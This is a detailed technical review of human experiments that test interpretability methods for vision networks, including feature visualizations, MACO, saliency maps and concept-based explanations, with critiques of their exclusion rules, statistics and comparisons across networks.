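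Participants tended to do better on trials where the two squares changed the activation by very different amounts than on trials where the amounts were nearly the same. Scores also varied more between units than between kinds of reference. One unit in the eighth module, which seems to respond to yellow and black together, was easy in most conditions, while participants did worse than chance on a unit in the second module. Averaging over such a mixture can hide a real benefit for the units that people can understand.

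The square is also often too large to separate the eyes from the face in the earlier example. In many photographs, a square that covers 16% of the image would hide a dog's eye along with most of its face. The paper acknowledges that the fixed size and shape limit how precisely the patches can cover the region that drives the unit. The experiment therefore tests whether people know roughly where the cause is. Supporters of feature visualization can still claim an advantage for finer distinctions, but they would need a more precise test to show it.

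Each score has a margin of error of 3 to 5 points, so feature visualizations could be about five points better or worse than natural exemplars. But an advantage as large as the one natural exemplars had in the replication would have been obvious.

### What the practice standard filters out

Zimmermann and colleagues analysed data from 250 of the 323 people who took part online. They had chosen five checks before collecting data, and replaced anyone who failed one. The checks varied between conditions.

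| Check | With reference images | Without reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | One block of four all correct, within five blocks | No required score |
| Catch trials | At least two of three correct | At least two of three correct |
| Side of the screen | Not always the same side | Not always the same side |
| Time on instructions | At least 20 seconds | At least 15 seconds |
| Total time | 90 to 900 seconds | 40 to 900 seconds |

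"All four correct" sounds strict, but someone who clicks at random can get there. The probability of passing one block by guessing is $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$, and the probability of passing at least one of five is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^5 \approx 0.28.$$

The catch trials are even easier to pass by guessing, with a pass rate of one half, because four of the eight equally likely sets of answers to the three trials have at least two correct. About 14% of people who guess throughout pass both checks, provided that they don't click too fast or always on the same side.

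Participants who passed by guessing can't have changed the scores much. If all 73 excluded participants were guessers in the conditions with references, a pass rate of 14% means that about 12 other guessers would have passed, or 6% of the 200 people analysed in those conditions. If those 12 scored 50% and the overall average was 67%, everyone else averaged about 68%.

Memory is a more serious weakness of the practice standard. The computer drew each block at random from a pool of only ten trials, and participants saw the correct answer after each trial. By the fifth block, most of the trials would be familiar. A person who didn't understand what the reference images were for, but remembered every answer and guessed on new trials, would have about a 98% chance of passing within five blocks. Few people remember pictures that well, so the actual chance for someone who doesn't understand the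 task must be between 28% and 98%. A pool large enough to avoid repeated trials would bring it back down to 28%.

The standard also makes it hard to measure the effect of practice. Participants did between four and twenty practice trials, depending on how quickly they reached the standard. Those who did many might well score lower in the main test than those who did few, simply because they were slower learners.

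### Were the groups comparable?

Zimmermann and colleagues set no standard for the no-explanation group because a practice trial without references has no obvious right answer. Requiring four correct answers in a row would have kept mostly lucky guessers. This group also needed different catch trials, so they replaced the wrong copy with one from another unit to make the answer obvious.

The exception still complicates the comparison between 60% and 67%, because it favours the references in two ways. People with references had to repeat the practice until they succeeded, so many of them probably had more training. People who could not meet the standard also dropped out of the reference conditions but stayed in the no-explanation condition.

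If, hypothetically, the practice standard removed a fifth of the participants, and these people would have scored ten points lower than the rest, removing them would raise the group's average by two points. Two of the seven points that separate the groups would then come from selection. The true share could be larger or smaller, because there are no scores for the people who failed the practice.

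The team also offered different payments, 0.70 dollars for the shorter session without references and 1.95 dollars for the others, aiming at the same hourly rate. But the participants it kept earned about 12 dollars an hour without references and 18 dollars with them. One group may therefore have had more people who choose tasks by the size of the fee.

Comparisons among the four kinds of reference are safer, because everyone in those conditions faced the same rules. But a practice standard can still hide a difference between them. If one kind of explanation is harder to use, its group needs more practice blocks and loses more of its weaker members. The people who reach the main test are then better trained and more able than they would otherwise have been, which narrows the difference in scores between conditions. The effect was probably small here, because the practice trials were chosen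 to be easy.

One remedy would be to train and screen all participants before assigning conditions. Everyone could practise with references on a few units, and the computer could then randomly choose who keeps the references for the main trials, so the groups would have had the same training and passed the same test. Another remedy would be to report the scores of everyone who started alongside the scores of those who passed the checks.

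### Loose limits on time

The last two checks set a minimum and maximum time for the session, so they were time limits of a sort, but they were too loose to put anyone under pressure. A participant with references who spent 20 seconds on the instructions and passed the first practice block had 880 seconds left for 25 trials, or about 35 seconds per trial. People took about 4 to 9 seconds per trial. The participants included in the analysis took 397 seconds on average for the whole session (standard deviation 146), so the maximum was almost three and a half standard deviations above the mean. Colin and colleagues used a similar rule in 2026, excluding people whose total time was more than three standard deviations from the average.

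These limits also gave participants little reason to hurry, because the checks were hidden from them. A limit on the whole session also does not limit the time for each trial, so someone could spend two minutes on one difficult photograph and make up the time on the others.

The minimum time affected the data more. The 90-second minimum excluded anyone who averaged less than about three seconds per trial after the shortest permitted look at the instructions. In the no-explanation condition the minimum was 40 seconds, which allowed about one second per trial. A lower minimum makes some sense there, because three pictures take less time to look at than twelve. But it let hasty participants stay in the no-explanation group when they would have been excluded from the others, which again tends to make the references look more useful.

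The replication had similar limits of 90 and 600 seconds, and its participants took 221 seconds on average. Neither experiment varied its limits, and the fixed fee probably affected speed more than the maximum time did.

### Fixed practice in the MACO study

In 2023 another group used covered patches to test a newer kind of feature visualization, with practice of a fixed length and no standard to reach. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a method called MACO. (The experiment with 174 participants in *Sparks of Explainability* is the same one.)

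MACO starts from the fact that any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Fel and colleagues found that the 2017 method produces images with far too much fine detail when they apply it to large recent networks. They therefore fix the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and let the computer adjust only the phases:

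$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\!\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\right].$$

Here $r$ stands for the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ for the phases, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the activation to maximize. The transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ crops the image at random and adds a little noise. An optional mask fades out the parts of the image that mattered little during the optimization.

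The team recruited 191 people through Prolific, another website for paid studies, and randomly assigned each person to see images from the 2017 method, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no images. Everyone answered questions about three networks: VGG16 and ResNet50, which are convolutional, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small tiles. The units came from the output layer, so each stood for a class such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot. The explanation for each unit was a grid of four images.

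Participants did six practice trials on two other classes, and a green or red frame showed them whether they were right. They then did 57 main trials without feedback. The no-explanation group had the same number of practice trials as the others, which avoided the imbalance in the 2021 experiment.

In a pilot study with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had done, at the positions that left the activation highest and lowest. One square often landed on empty background, and people without any explanation answered 83% of the trials correctly. For the main study, the team moved that square onto another object or another part of the same one. This was less of a problem in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, probably because most of its units came from intermediate layers and did not represent the main object in the picture.

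### Did MACO help?

Fel and colleagues used logistic regression to compare the conditions by their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Compared with the no-explanation condition, the log-odds were 0.69 higher for MACO with the mask and 0.92 higher without it, each with a standard error of 0.13. Both versions also did significantly better than the 2017 method but did not differ significantly from each other.

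If people without an explanation were right 60% of the time, these differences would mean they were right about 75% of the time with the masked MACO images, 79% with the unmasked ones and 66% with the 2017 images. Participants found the vision transformer harder to predict than either convolutional network.

The 2017 method's estimated advantage over no explanation was 0.26, about twice its standard error, but it was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The paper concludes from this that the method does not help people understand these deeper models, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports. In the 2021 experiment, the rise from 60% to 67% amounts to 0.30 on the same scale, so the two studies agree quite well that the older visualizations help a little.

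In the MACO study, people with and without explanations had equally long practice and the same exclusion rule, and the 2017 images still gave about the same benefit. This is some evidence that selection and extra practice did not create most of the seven-point gap in 2021, but it isn't strong, because the networks, the units and the placement of the squares were all different.

The exclusion rule in the MACO study has its own weakness. Fel and colleagues dropped 17 people whose scores in the main trials were significantly below chance, which for 57 trials means 21 correct answers or fewer. Someone who guessed would score that low only about 3% of the time, so even if all 191 participants had guessed, you would expect about six such scores. Most of the 17 probably had the task backwards and chose the picture in which the important part was covered.

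Excluding them is understandable, but the rule uses the same scores the experiment is meant to measure, and it keeps nearly all guessers. A practice standard would have revealed the misunderstanding earlier. Someone who has the task backwards gets a red frame on almost every practice trial, and if she has to repeat the block until she gets it right, she will usually find out why.

No condition in the MACO study included natural exemplars, so the study did not test whether MACO images are better than photographs. Colin and colleagues also used MACO images in 2026, but always showed them next to photographs.

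Since then, *VITAL* (2025) has compared its images with those from MACO and the 2017 method on ResNet50. The covered-patch study had 42 participants, who were given a demonstration before the questions. For units that stand for classes, the scores were 100% for VITAL, 93% for MACO and 90% for the 2017 method. For units inside the network, they were 95%, 89% and 87%.

The percentages for classes match 42, 39 and 38 correct answers out of 42, so VITAL's lead over MACO there is three answers. *VITAL* reports no score for people without an explanation. In the pilot by Fel and colleagues, people reached 83% without one, so the picture may add very little to a score of 90%.

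## Experiments that vary how much people see

The second laboratory experiment in Tübingen, from 2020, varied the number of reference images shown for each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues always showed nine, and Fel and colleagues always showed four.

In interviews after Experiment I, a few participants told Borowski and colleagues that they had answered by elimination. The team therefore wanted to know how people would do without weakly activating references, and also whether nine references help more than one. Publications on feature visualization differ on both points. Some print a single strongly activating image per unit, others print several, and Olah and colleagues (2017) printed images from both ends of the activation range.

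### One reference image or eighteen

The two choices give four layouts: one strongly activating image; one strongly and one weakly activating image; nine strongly activating images; and nine of each. All 23 participants did 20 main trials per layout with natural references and another 20 with synthetic ones, for a total of 160 main trials per person.

Units differ a lot in difficulty, so it matters which units go with which layout. If everyone had seen the easy units with eighteen references and the hard ones with a single reference, the extra images would have seemed more useful than they are. The team therefore drew four sets of 20 units, each with the same mix of modules and branches, and rotated the sets through the layouts. The plan for the first four participants looked like this, with numbers for the layouts and letters for the sets of units:

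| Participant | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 with A | 1 with B | 2 with C | 3 with D |
| 2 | 0 with B | 2 with D | 1 with C | 3 with A |
| 3 | 3 with B | 1 with D | 2 with A | 0 with C |
| 4 | 3 with C | 2 with B | 1 with A | 0 with D |

Each layout appears with each set exactly once, so an easy set helps all the layouts equally. The next four participants followed the same plan with the order of the natural and synthetic blocks reversed.

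The plan also controls for practice, though less completely. Layouts 0 and 3 always come first or last, and layouts 1 and 2 always come in the middle. All four have the same average position, so steady improvement over the session would favour none of them. But people often improve quickly at first and then level off, which would put layouts 0 and 3 at a slight disadvantage. The comparison between those two is still fair, and they are the smallest and largest layouts if the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists them. The balance is also imperfect because neither ten experts nor thirteen lay people divide evenly into groups of four.

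The paper gives exact scores for the smallest and largest layouts:

| Reference images | Natural | d′ | Synthetic | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating | 73% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.51 |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 91% | 1.90 | 72% | 0.82 |

(The abstract reports 65% for a single synthetic image.) The margins of error are 3 to 5 points. The paper shows results for the two layouts in between only in a graph. Accuracy was higher with natural references in all four layouts. Adding references and adding weakly activating images both tended to raise accuracy, but some of the differences were not significant. The printed numbers don't show how much of the 18-point gain with natural references came from each change.

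Two other things changed along with the number of images. First, the team planned to draw the photographs for the one-reference layouts from the 40 most extreme at each end of the ranking, and those for the nine-reference layouts from the 200 most extreme. Queries in the one-reference layouts were therefore probably a little more extreme, which should have made them easier, so this can't explain their lower scores. Second, when the computer made nine synthetic images for a unit, an extra rule pushed them to differ from one another. Borowski and colleagues suspect that this rule contributed to some confusing images, such as ones where the direction of lines appeared random. The nine synthetic images may therefore have helped less than nine clearer ones would have.

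### What the conversion to d′ adds

In percentages, participants gained 18 points with natural references and 8 with synthetic ones, a little more than twice as much. In $d'$ they gained 1.03 and 0.31, more than three times as much. The percentages understate the difference because 91% is close to the ceiling. For the natural references in the largest layout, the calculation is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.91) \approx 1.414 \times 1.341 \approx 1.90.$$

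The change in $d'$ also shows how much the additional images helped. If each reference image supplied independent evidence of equal quality, $d'$ would grow with the square root of the number of images. Going from one image to eighteen would multiply it by $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$, and participants would have reached over 99% accuracy with natural references and about 94% with synthetic ones. $d'$ grew by a factor of only 2.2 with natural references and 1.6 with synthetic ones. In this simple model, eighteen natural images provided about as much evidence as five independent ones, and eighteen synthetic images provided less than three independent ones would.

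Some shortfall is unsurprising, because nine photographs of striped things repeat much of the same information and some of the difficulty comes from the query images, which more reference images don't make clearer. Still, someone who sees only one picture of a unit, as in many publications, learns much less from it than the Tübingen participants learned from eighteen.

These values of $d'$ are approximate because they come from averaged percentages. If one person scores 99% and another 83%, their average of 91% converts to a $d'$ of 1.90, but their individual values of 3.29 and 1.35 average 2.32. The error is much smaller at lower scores. If two people score 80% and 64%, their average of 72% converts to 0.82, while their individual values average 0.85. The conversion therefore probably understates the gain with natural references.

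Calculating $d'$ for each person and then averaging would avoid this error, but $d'$ is infinite for a perfect score. Someone with a long-run rate of 91% has a 15% chance of getting all 20 trials right, so three or four of the 23 participants would probably have had $d'$ values that needed an arbitrary correction.

### Does elimination count as understanding?

People can answer by elimination without any idea of what the unit responds to. In Borowski and colleagues' task, this counts as a correct prediction, which is reasonable to some extent because knowing which photographs leave a unit inactive is knowledge about the unit. Earlier research, including work by Been Kim and colleagues in 2016, also suggested that negative examples help people understand a dataset.

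Weakly activating images can also help by correcting a wrong idea. If all the strongly activating photographs show dogs on grass, a participant may think that the unit responds to grass. A weakly activating photograph of an empty lawn would show her that it does not. She would then understand the unit better, which would help her with any later query. But the very bottom of the ranking will seldom include such an image, because the images there usually have little in common with those at the top.

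Elimination is of little use outside the experiment. The wrong answers came from the 20 least activating photographs, and a photograph picked at random has only a 0.04% chance of being among them, so an engineer comparing two ordinary photographs can almost never rule one out this way. Differences at the bottom of the ranking also have little effect on the network. The team measured activations before a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a photograph that drives a unit far below zero affects later layers in much the same way as one that drives it just below.

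Elimination is therefore best treated as a separate skill. Researchers can prevent it by showing only strongly activating references, as Zimmermann and colleagues did online. Another option is to keep the weakly activating references but take the wrong query from the middle of the ranking, so that neither query looks like those references.

### Uncovering faces a few pixels at a time

Experimenters can control how much people see more finely by varying the number of visible pixels than by varying the number of whole images. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) used saliency maps to decide which pixels of a photograph people could see, and varied how many they saw.

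The photographs showed angry and happy faces. The network was EmoPy, an open-source program that classifies emotional expressions. Three saliency methods ranked the pixels of each face by their importance to the network. The plain gradient measures how strongly the output changes with each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network.

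For every face and method, Biessmann and Refiano made ten versions that showed the top 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, 19, 26, 34, 45 or 60% of the pixels. Each version shows roughly a third more pixels than the one before. They chose this spacing because, under the Weber–Fechner law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

The experiment tested whether saliency methods pick out the pixels that people need to recognize an emotion. The 62 Mechanical Turk participants saw ten faces with three methods at ten levels, or 300 images in about ten minutes. For each image they clicked on "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know". The correct answer was the emotion in the photograph, regardless of the network's prediction, so this was not forward simulation.

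With 6% of the pixels visible, participants named an emotion in 663 of 1,860 cases. At 60% they always named the correct one. In between, accuracy was highest with guided backpropagation and lowest with the plain gradient. The differences between methods were largest at around 15% and disappeared above 45%. Reaction times were short when almost everything was hidden, peaked at around 15% and then fell. Biessmann and Refiano think people gave up quickly on the faintest images, worked hardest on the intermediate ones, and later kept clicking on the answer they had already chosen.

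The lowest accuracy was about 20%, which is no worse than guessing because "I don't know" never counted as correct. When participants saw 6% of the pixels, only 36% of the responses named an emotion. If all of those had been guesses, half of them, or 18% of all responses, would have been correct.

The third button also lets participants' caution affect their scores, which the two-option format avoids. With 6 to 15% of the pixels visible, participants were nearly twice as likely to name an emotion with guided backpropagation as with the plain gradient. People who answer more often get more right, even by luck, so part of guided backpropagation's lead could come from participants' greater willingness to answer. They may well have been right to feel more confident with its images, but the accuracy curves can't show how much of the lead came from that confidence.

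The order of the images also limits what the curves can show. Participants saw each face go from faint to clear, so they had already seen four fainter versions by the time they saw 15% of it. Someone who saw the 15% version first might do worse. Participants also saw each face again with the other two methods, after they had already seen most of it. The random order spread this advantage evenly across the methods, but the advantage probably raised accuracy at the low levels.

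### People and the network disagree

Biessmann and Refiano also fed the masked faces to EmoPy and measured its accuracy. Researchers often use such tests instead of experiments on people, assuming that a good saliency map keeps the pixels the network needs. The three methods had no stable ranking by the network's accuracy, and at some levels the plain gradient, the worst method for people, ranked first. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that such tests don't represent what is useful to people.

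The conclusion may be right, but EmoPy is a poor network to base it on. It classified only 59% of the unmasked faces correctly. Of the 114 faces, 69 were happy, so a program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 61%. If a network can barely do the task, its accuracy on masked images will be mostly noise, and no saliency method could have clearly outperformed the others.

Guided backpropagation did best with people, but it was among the methods that did badly in the 2018 randomization test by Adebayo and colleagues. So it may have done well with people just because it draws recognizable faces.

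When the network was wrong, participants tended to give the same wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano take this as a sign that intuitive explanations lead people to follow an algorithm's mistakes. But participants never saw the network's answer, and the trend could arise simply because they gave more answers of every kind, including wrong ones, with guided backpropagation.

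### Five percent of a photograph

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues at TUD Dresden University of Technology showed people 5% of a photograph and covered the rest in black. They kept this amount fixed and chose the visible part in four ways. One used the eye movements of 25 people who had looked at the photographs in an earlier study, and another used outlines those people had drawn around the most relevant area. The other two used the saliency methods Grad-CAM and XRAI, applied to a ResNet-152 that the team had trained to recognize scenes. Grad-CAM highlights the places where the network's last convolutional layer supports the chosen class. XRAI divides the image into regions and then ranks them.

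In each trial, participants saw a label such as "desert" for one second, then saw part of a photograph and pressed a key to say whether it matched. They had practised with feedback on 20 complete photographs, and got no feedback afterwards. The 60 photographs showed objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Everyone saw all 60 in four blocks, one for each way of choosing which part to show. With 24 participants, each possible order of the blocks occurred once.

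The first experiment had a problem with elimination much like the one in Tübingen. A wrong label could come from any other class, so a participant who saw only a dark square could reject "desert" without recognizing a computer monitor. Müller and colleagues found that people did very well on trials with wrong labels however the visible part had been chosen. They then repeated the experiment with 24 new people and took every wrong label from the same type of scene, so that an office could only appear as a "dining room". The error rates in this second experiment were:

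| Visible part chosen by | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawings | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

Neither Grad-CAM nor XRAI was better overall. People made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI on objects, but more than twice as many with XRAI as with Grad-CAM on indoor scenes. They were also slower where they made more errors, so they weren't trading accuracy for speed. They took 1.29 seconds with XRAI on indoor scenes and about one second in the other three conditions.

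The pictures suggest that this happened because the two methods showed different parts of each photograph. Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the top, which is easier to recognize. XRAI tended to show uniform areas with clear edges, such as chair seats and blank monitors, whereas Grad-CAM tended to include the dishes on a dining table. An average over all the photographs would have hidden this pattern, and XRAI would have looked better in a study that used only objects.

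The network's results for the saliency methods matched people's more closely than EmoPy's had. When the network classified the same 5% of the object photographs, the right class was among its top five guesses in 50% of cases with XRAI and 30% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did better on landscapes, as it did with people, although the network rarely succeeded on them. Unlike people, the network did far worse with eye movements (35% on objects) than with drawings (80%), perhaps because eye movements produce scattered blobs. The comparison is rough, since the network chose among 365 classes while people only accepted or rejected one label.

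Müller and colleagues varied the visible share of each photograph only for the network, from 5 to 50%. Larger shares helped it with indoor scenes and landscapes but tended to hurt it on objects, probably because they added distracting surroundings. The study doesn't show whether people would follow the same pattern. It also has no condition without an explanation, because removing the black cover would reveal the whole photograph and make the task much easier. The errors therefore provide a ranking of the four ways of choosing 5% of a photograph, but no evidence that any of them is useful to someone who can see all of it.

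A 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues did vary how much people saw, and it had a different result. They divided photographs into 50 pieces and revealed them one after another. People needed fewer pieces when a network chose the order than when other people did. According to Müller and colleagues, this is because people who rank pieces by relevance put the main object first and leave out the surroundings, which viewers need to recognize a scene. In Dresden, the parts people chose included plenty of the surroundings.

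### When more concepts did not help

Some explanations list concepts, such as "bed" or "stove", each with a weight for or against a class. The methods that produce these lists can use hundreds of concepts. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested how many concepts people can handle. Its 125 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, were in four groups. Three groups saw 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively, and the fourth saw ten example photographs for a class instead.

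Each person worked on ten photographs. People who were shown concepts ticked the ones they could find in each photograph, and the computer used their ticks to update a score for each of four scene classes. The class with the highest score counted as the prediction of the network's output, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts found | Network's output predicted |
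|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Ten example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People took almost three times as long with 32 concepts as with 8 and predicted the network's behavior no better. They also overlooked a larger share of the concepts that were present. Haste may be part of the reason, since they spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept when there were 8 and only 1.4 when there were 32. People chose their own pace, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer list from the effect of spending less time on each concept.

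More recent work treats these numbers as a guideline. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that most of its explanations contain 8 or fewer concepts, and describes this as the range that earlier work found optimal for human accuracy. The evidence for an optimum is weak. Accuracy with 8 concepts was only 1.2 points higher than with 32, and if each group had about 31 people, the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about six points for that difference. The time saved is a much better reason to keep lists short. Participants' preferences also support a limit, though a looser one, since 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% wanted 64.

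Studies from 2025 and 2026 seldom vary only the number of items people see. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, had people judge from the displayed concepts alone whether a model was right. Some lists had as many as 70 concepts, but the length depended on the method that produced the list, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of concept quality. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 participants saw the ten images that most activate a concept, with or without saliency maps, so the study varied the information added to the images but not their number.

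*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) kept the number of images at five and varied what they had in common. Its 59 participants rated a simulated program that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision was explained with five other photographs that the program supposedly processed as similar to the original. The program presumably relies on a feature, such as the person's distance from the tracks, if all five photographs match the original in it, and presumably doesn't if they vary.

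A program that relies on the background will fail in new places, so participants should have rated it lower when all five photographs had the same background. They gave it 55.0 out of 100 in that case and 53.6 when the backgrounds varied, which was not a significant difference. For distance, which does matter, the ratings were 60.1 and 48.5. These ratings are opinions, and people might still notice the background if they had to predict the program's next decision. But an instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the program would fail on other images. Only 5 of the 59 rated it at least five points higher when the backgrounds varied.

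## Large comparisons across networks and levels of difficulty

Most of the experiments on hidden units described so far used the same network, InceptionV1. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel applied the Tübingen matching task to nine networks and recruited more than 1,900 people on Mechanical Turk. They wanted to know whether units had become easier to understand as networks grew larger and more accurate. Their paper, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found no such improvement.

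There were reasons to hope that larger networks and more training data would make units easier to understand. Networks trained on more data classify images more like people do, so their units might respond to things that people recognize. A larger network also has more units, so there is less need for a single unit to respond to several unrelated things.

### Nine networks and one task

The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The team also tested a ResNet-50, a wider version of it, a DenseNet-201 and a vision transformer called ViT-B. Two more networks were "Clip" versions of the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B, trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The last was a "robust" ResNet-50, trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool a classifier.

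For each network, a computer drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, repeating this until it had 84 units. Drawing directly from all the units would have favoured the later layers of convolutional networks, which usually contain more units.

Trials had the same layout as in the laboratory, but the photographs were even more extreme. The team ranked more than a million ImageNet photographs for each unit, then took the strongly activating references from the top 180 and the correct query from the next 20. The correct queries therefore came from the top 0.016% of the ranking, whereas the laboratory queries came from the top 0.25%.

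Participants did at least five practice trials and had to get them all right within two or three attempts (the paper gives both limits). They then did 40 main trials, each about a different unit, mixed with five catch trials. They saw the correct answer after every trial. Someone who guessed throughout had less than a 2% chance of passing both the practice and the catch trials, compared with 14% in the covered-patch experiment of 2021.

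### Why 84 units and 30 answers each

Testing every unit would have cost too much, so the team calculated in advance how small a sample would be enough. The first authors and other members of the laboratory did a pilot study on GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. The two networks' average scores differed by 10 percentage points, and the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. The team decided that a difference of 10 points would matter in practice.

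The difference divided by the standard deviation is 0.67. To have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of this size, with a 1% risk of a false alarm, an ordinary comparison of two averages needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(2.58 + 1.64)^2}{0.67^2} \approx 79$$

units per network, where 2.58 and 1.64 are the values of the normal distribution that belong to the two percentages. The team planned to use a test that doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution and needs slightly more data. Its software gave 86.

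With 30 answers per unit, the standard error of a unit's score is at most $\sqrt{0.25/30} \approx 0.09$, or 9 percentage points, just under the 10 that the team was willing to accept.

Finally, the team had to decide how many trials each person would do. Long sessions bore people, but short ones waste money on instructions. The team settled on 55 trials, made up of 40 main trials, 5 catch trials and an allowance of 10 for practice. With 86 units it would have needed $86 \times 30 / 40 = 64.5$ people per network, so it reduced the number of units to 84, which requires exactly 63.

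Thirty answers per unit make sense for scoring each unit, but they are an inefficient way to measure a network's average. Suppose the true scores of units vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 13 points. With 84 units and 30 answers each, the standard error of the network's average is about 1.6 points. If the team had spread the same 2,520 answers over as many different units, the standard error would have been 0.8 points. Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot study before their 2026 experiment, and tested between 500 and 1,300 features per network with few repetitions.

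If scores vary as much as in the pilot, the standard error of the difference between two networks is about 2.3 points, so a gap of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

### No gain from size

With natural references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Accuracy was slightly lower for ConvNeXt-B and the two vision transformers than for GoogLeNet. Most of the differences between networks were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the tests do not fully support the claim, on the project page for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, that GoogLeNet is still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art models. But the study does rule out a large benefit of scale, since ConvNeXt-B has thirteen times as many parameters as GoogLeNet and an improvement of ten percentage points would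 have been easy to detect.

The networks' accuracy at classifying images, which ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, was also unrelated to participants' scores with natural references. With synthetic references, participants tended to do worse on the more accurate networks.

Feature visualizations helped less than photographs on all seven convolutional networks. The team left them out for the vision transformers because it knew of no sound way to make them. To treat the networks fairly, the team tuned two settings of the 2017 method separately for each unit and made sure every visualization activated its unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. The other settings were those the method's designers had chosen for GoogLeNet, so the method may still suit that network best. Visualizations worked better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, as earlier researchers had predicted,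 but photographs were still far more helpful on the robust network.

Participants were also worse at judging their own performance when they saw synthetic references. Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for almost all networks with natural references, but for at most two networks with synthetic references.

Scores varied much more between units within a network than between networks. The team found no simple rule for identifying the easy units. A layer's position mattered only in the two CLIP networks, where units in later layers were easier. Neither the contrast within a unit's grid of activations nor how rarely the unit responded predicted its score.

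### Elimination and the ranking of networks

Colin and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that elimination works better on some networks than on others, which is a further problem with ranking networks by raw scores. In their control experiment, people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32. In the nine-network study, the scores had been 83% and 80%. Subtracting the control scores leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

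Colin and colleagues are right that elimination makes the raw scores hard to compare, but the reversal depends on the arithmetic. Percentages bunch up near the top, so subtracting them penalizes the higher score. If elimination and the strongly activating references instead supply independent evidence, and people combine the two as well as possible, the squares of their $d'$ values add up. What the references contribute is then

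$$\sqrt{1.35^2 - 0.36^2} \approx 1.30$$

for ResNet-50 and $\sqrt{1.19^2 - 0.13^2} \approx 1.18$ for ViT-B/32. These values correspond to accuracies of 82% and 80%, and ResNet-50 is ahead again. The safest conclusion is that nobody knows which of the two has the more understandable units.

### What happens with less extreme photographs

All these scores come from photographs at the ends of the ranking. To see how much this matters, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50 with less extreme queries, but still took the reference images from the ends. The strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations at the medium level, the 95th at the hard level and the 85th at the very hard level. The weakly activating query became less extreme in the same way.

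The table shows what these percentiles mean for a collection of 1.28 million photographs. The last two columns are calculated, not measured. The first of them gives the gap between the two queries in standard deviations of the unit's activation, assuming that activations are normally distributed. The second estimates people's scores, starting from the 83% they scored on ResNet-50 with natural references and assuming that $d'$ shrinks in proportion to the gap.

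| Level | Photographs that activate the unit more than the correct query | Gap between queries | Accuracy to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 190 | 7.2 | 83% |
| Medium | 12,800 | 4.7 | 73% |
| Hard | 64,000 | 3.3 | 67% |
| Very hard | 192,000 | 2.1 | 61% |

The paper shows the measured accuracies only in a graph, and describes the fall from easy to medium with natural references as drastic. Accuracy kept falling at the harder levels. The calculation suggests that much of such a fall is unavoidable, because images with more similar activations are harder to tell apart even for someone who understands the unit. But it also shows that the change from easy to medium was mild, since the correct photograph at the medium level still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of all photographs did.

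Even the very hard level is easier than ordinary use. Two randomly chosen photographs differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, roughly half the gap at that level. A small change in the queries can therefore lower accuracy well below the approximate upper bound from the laboratory.

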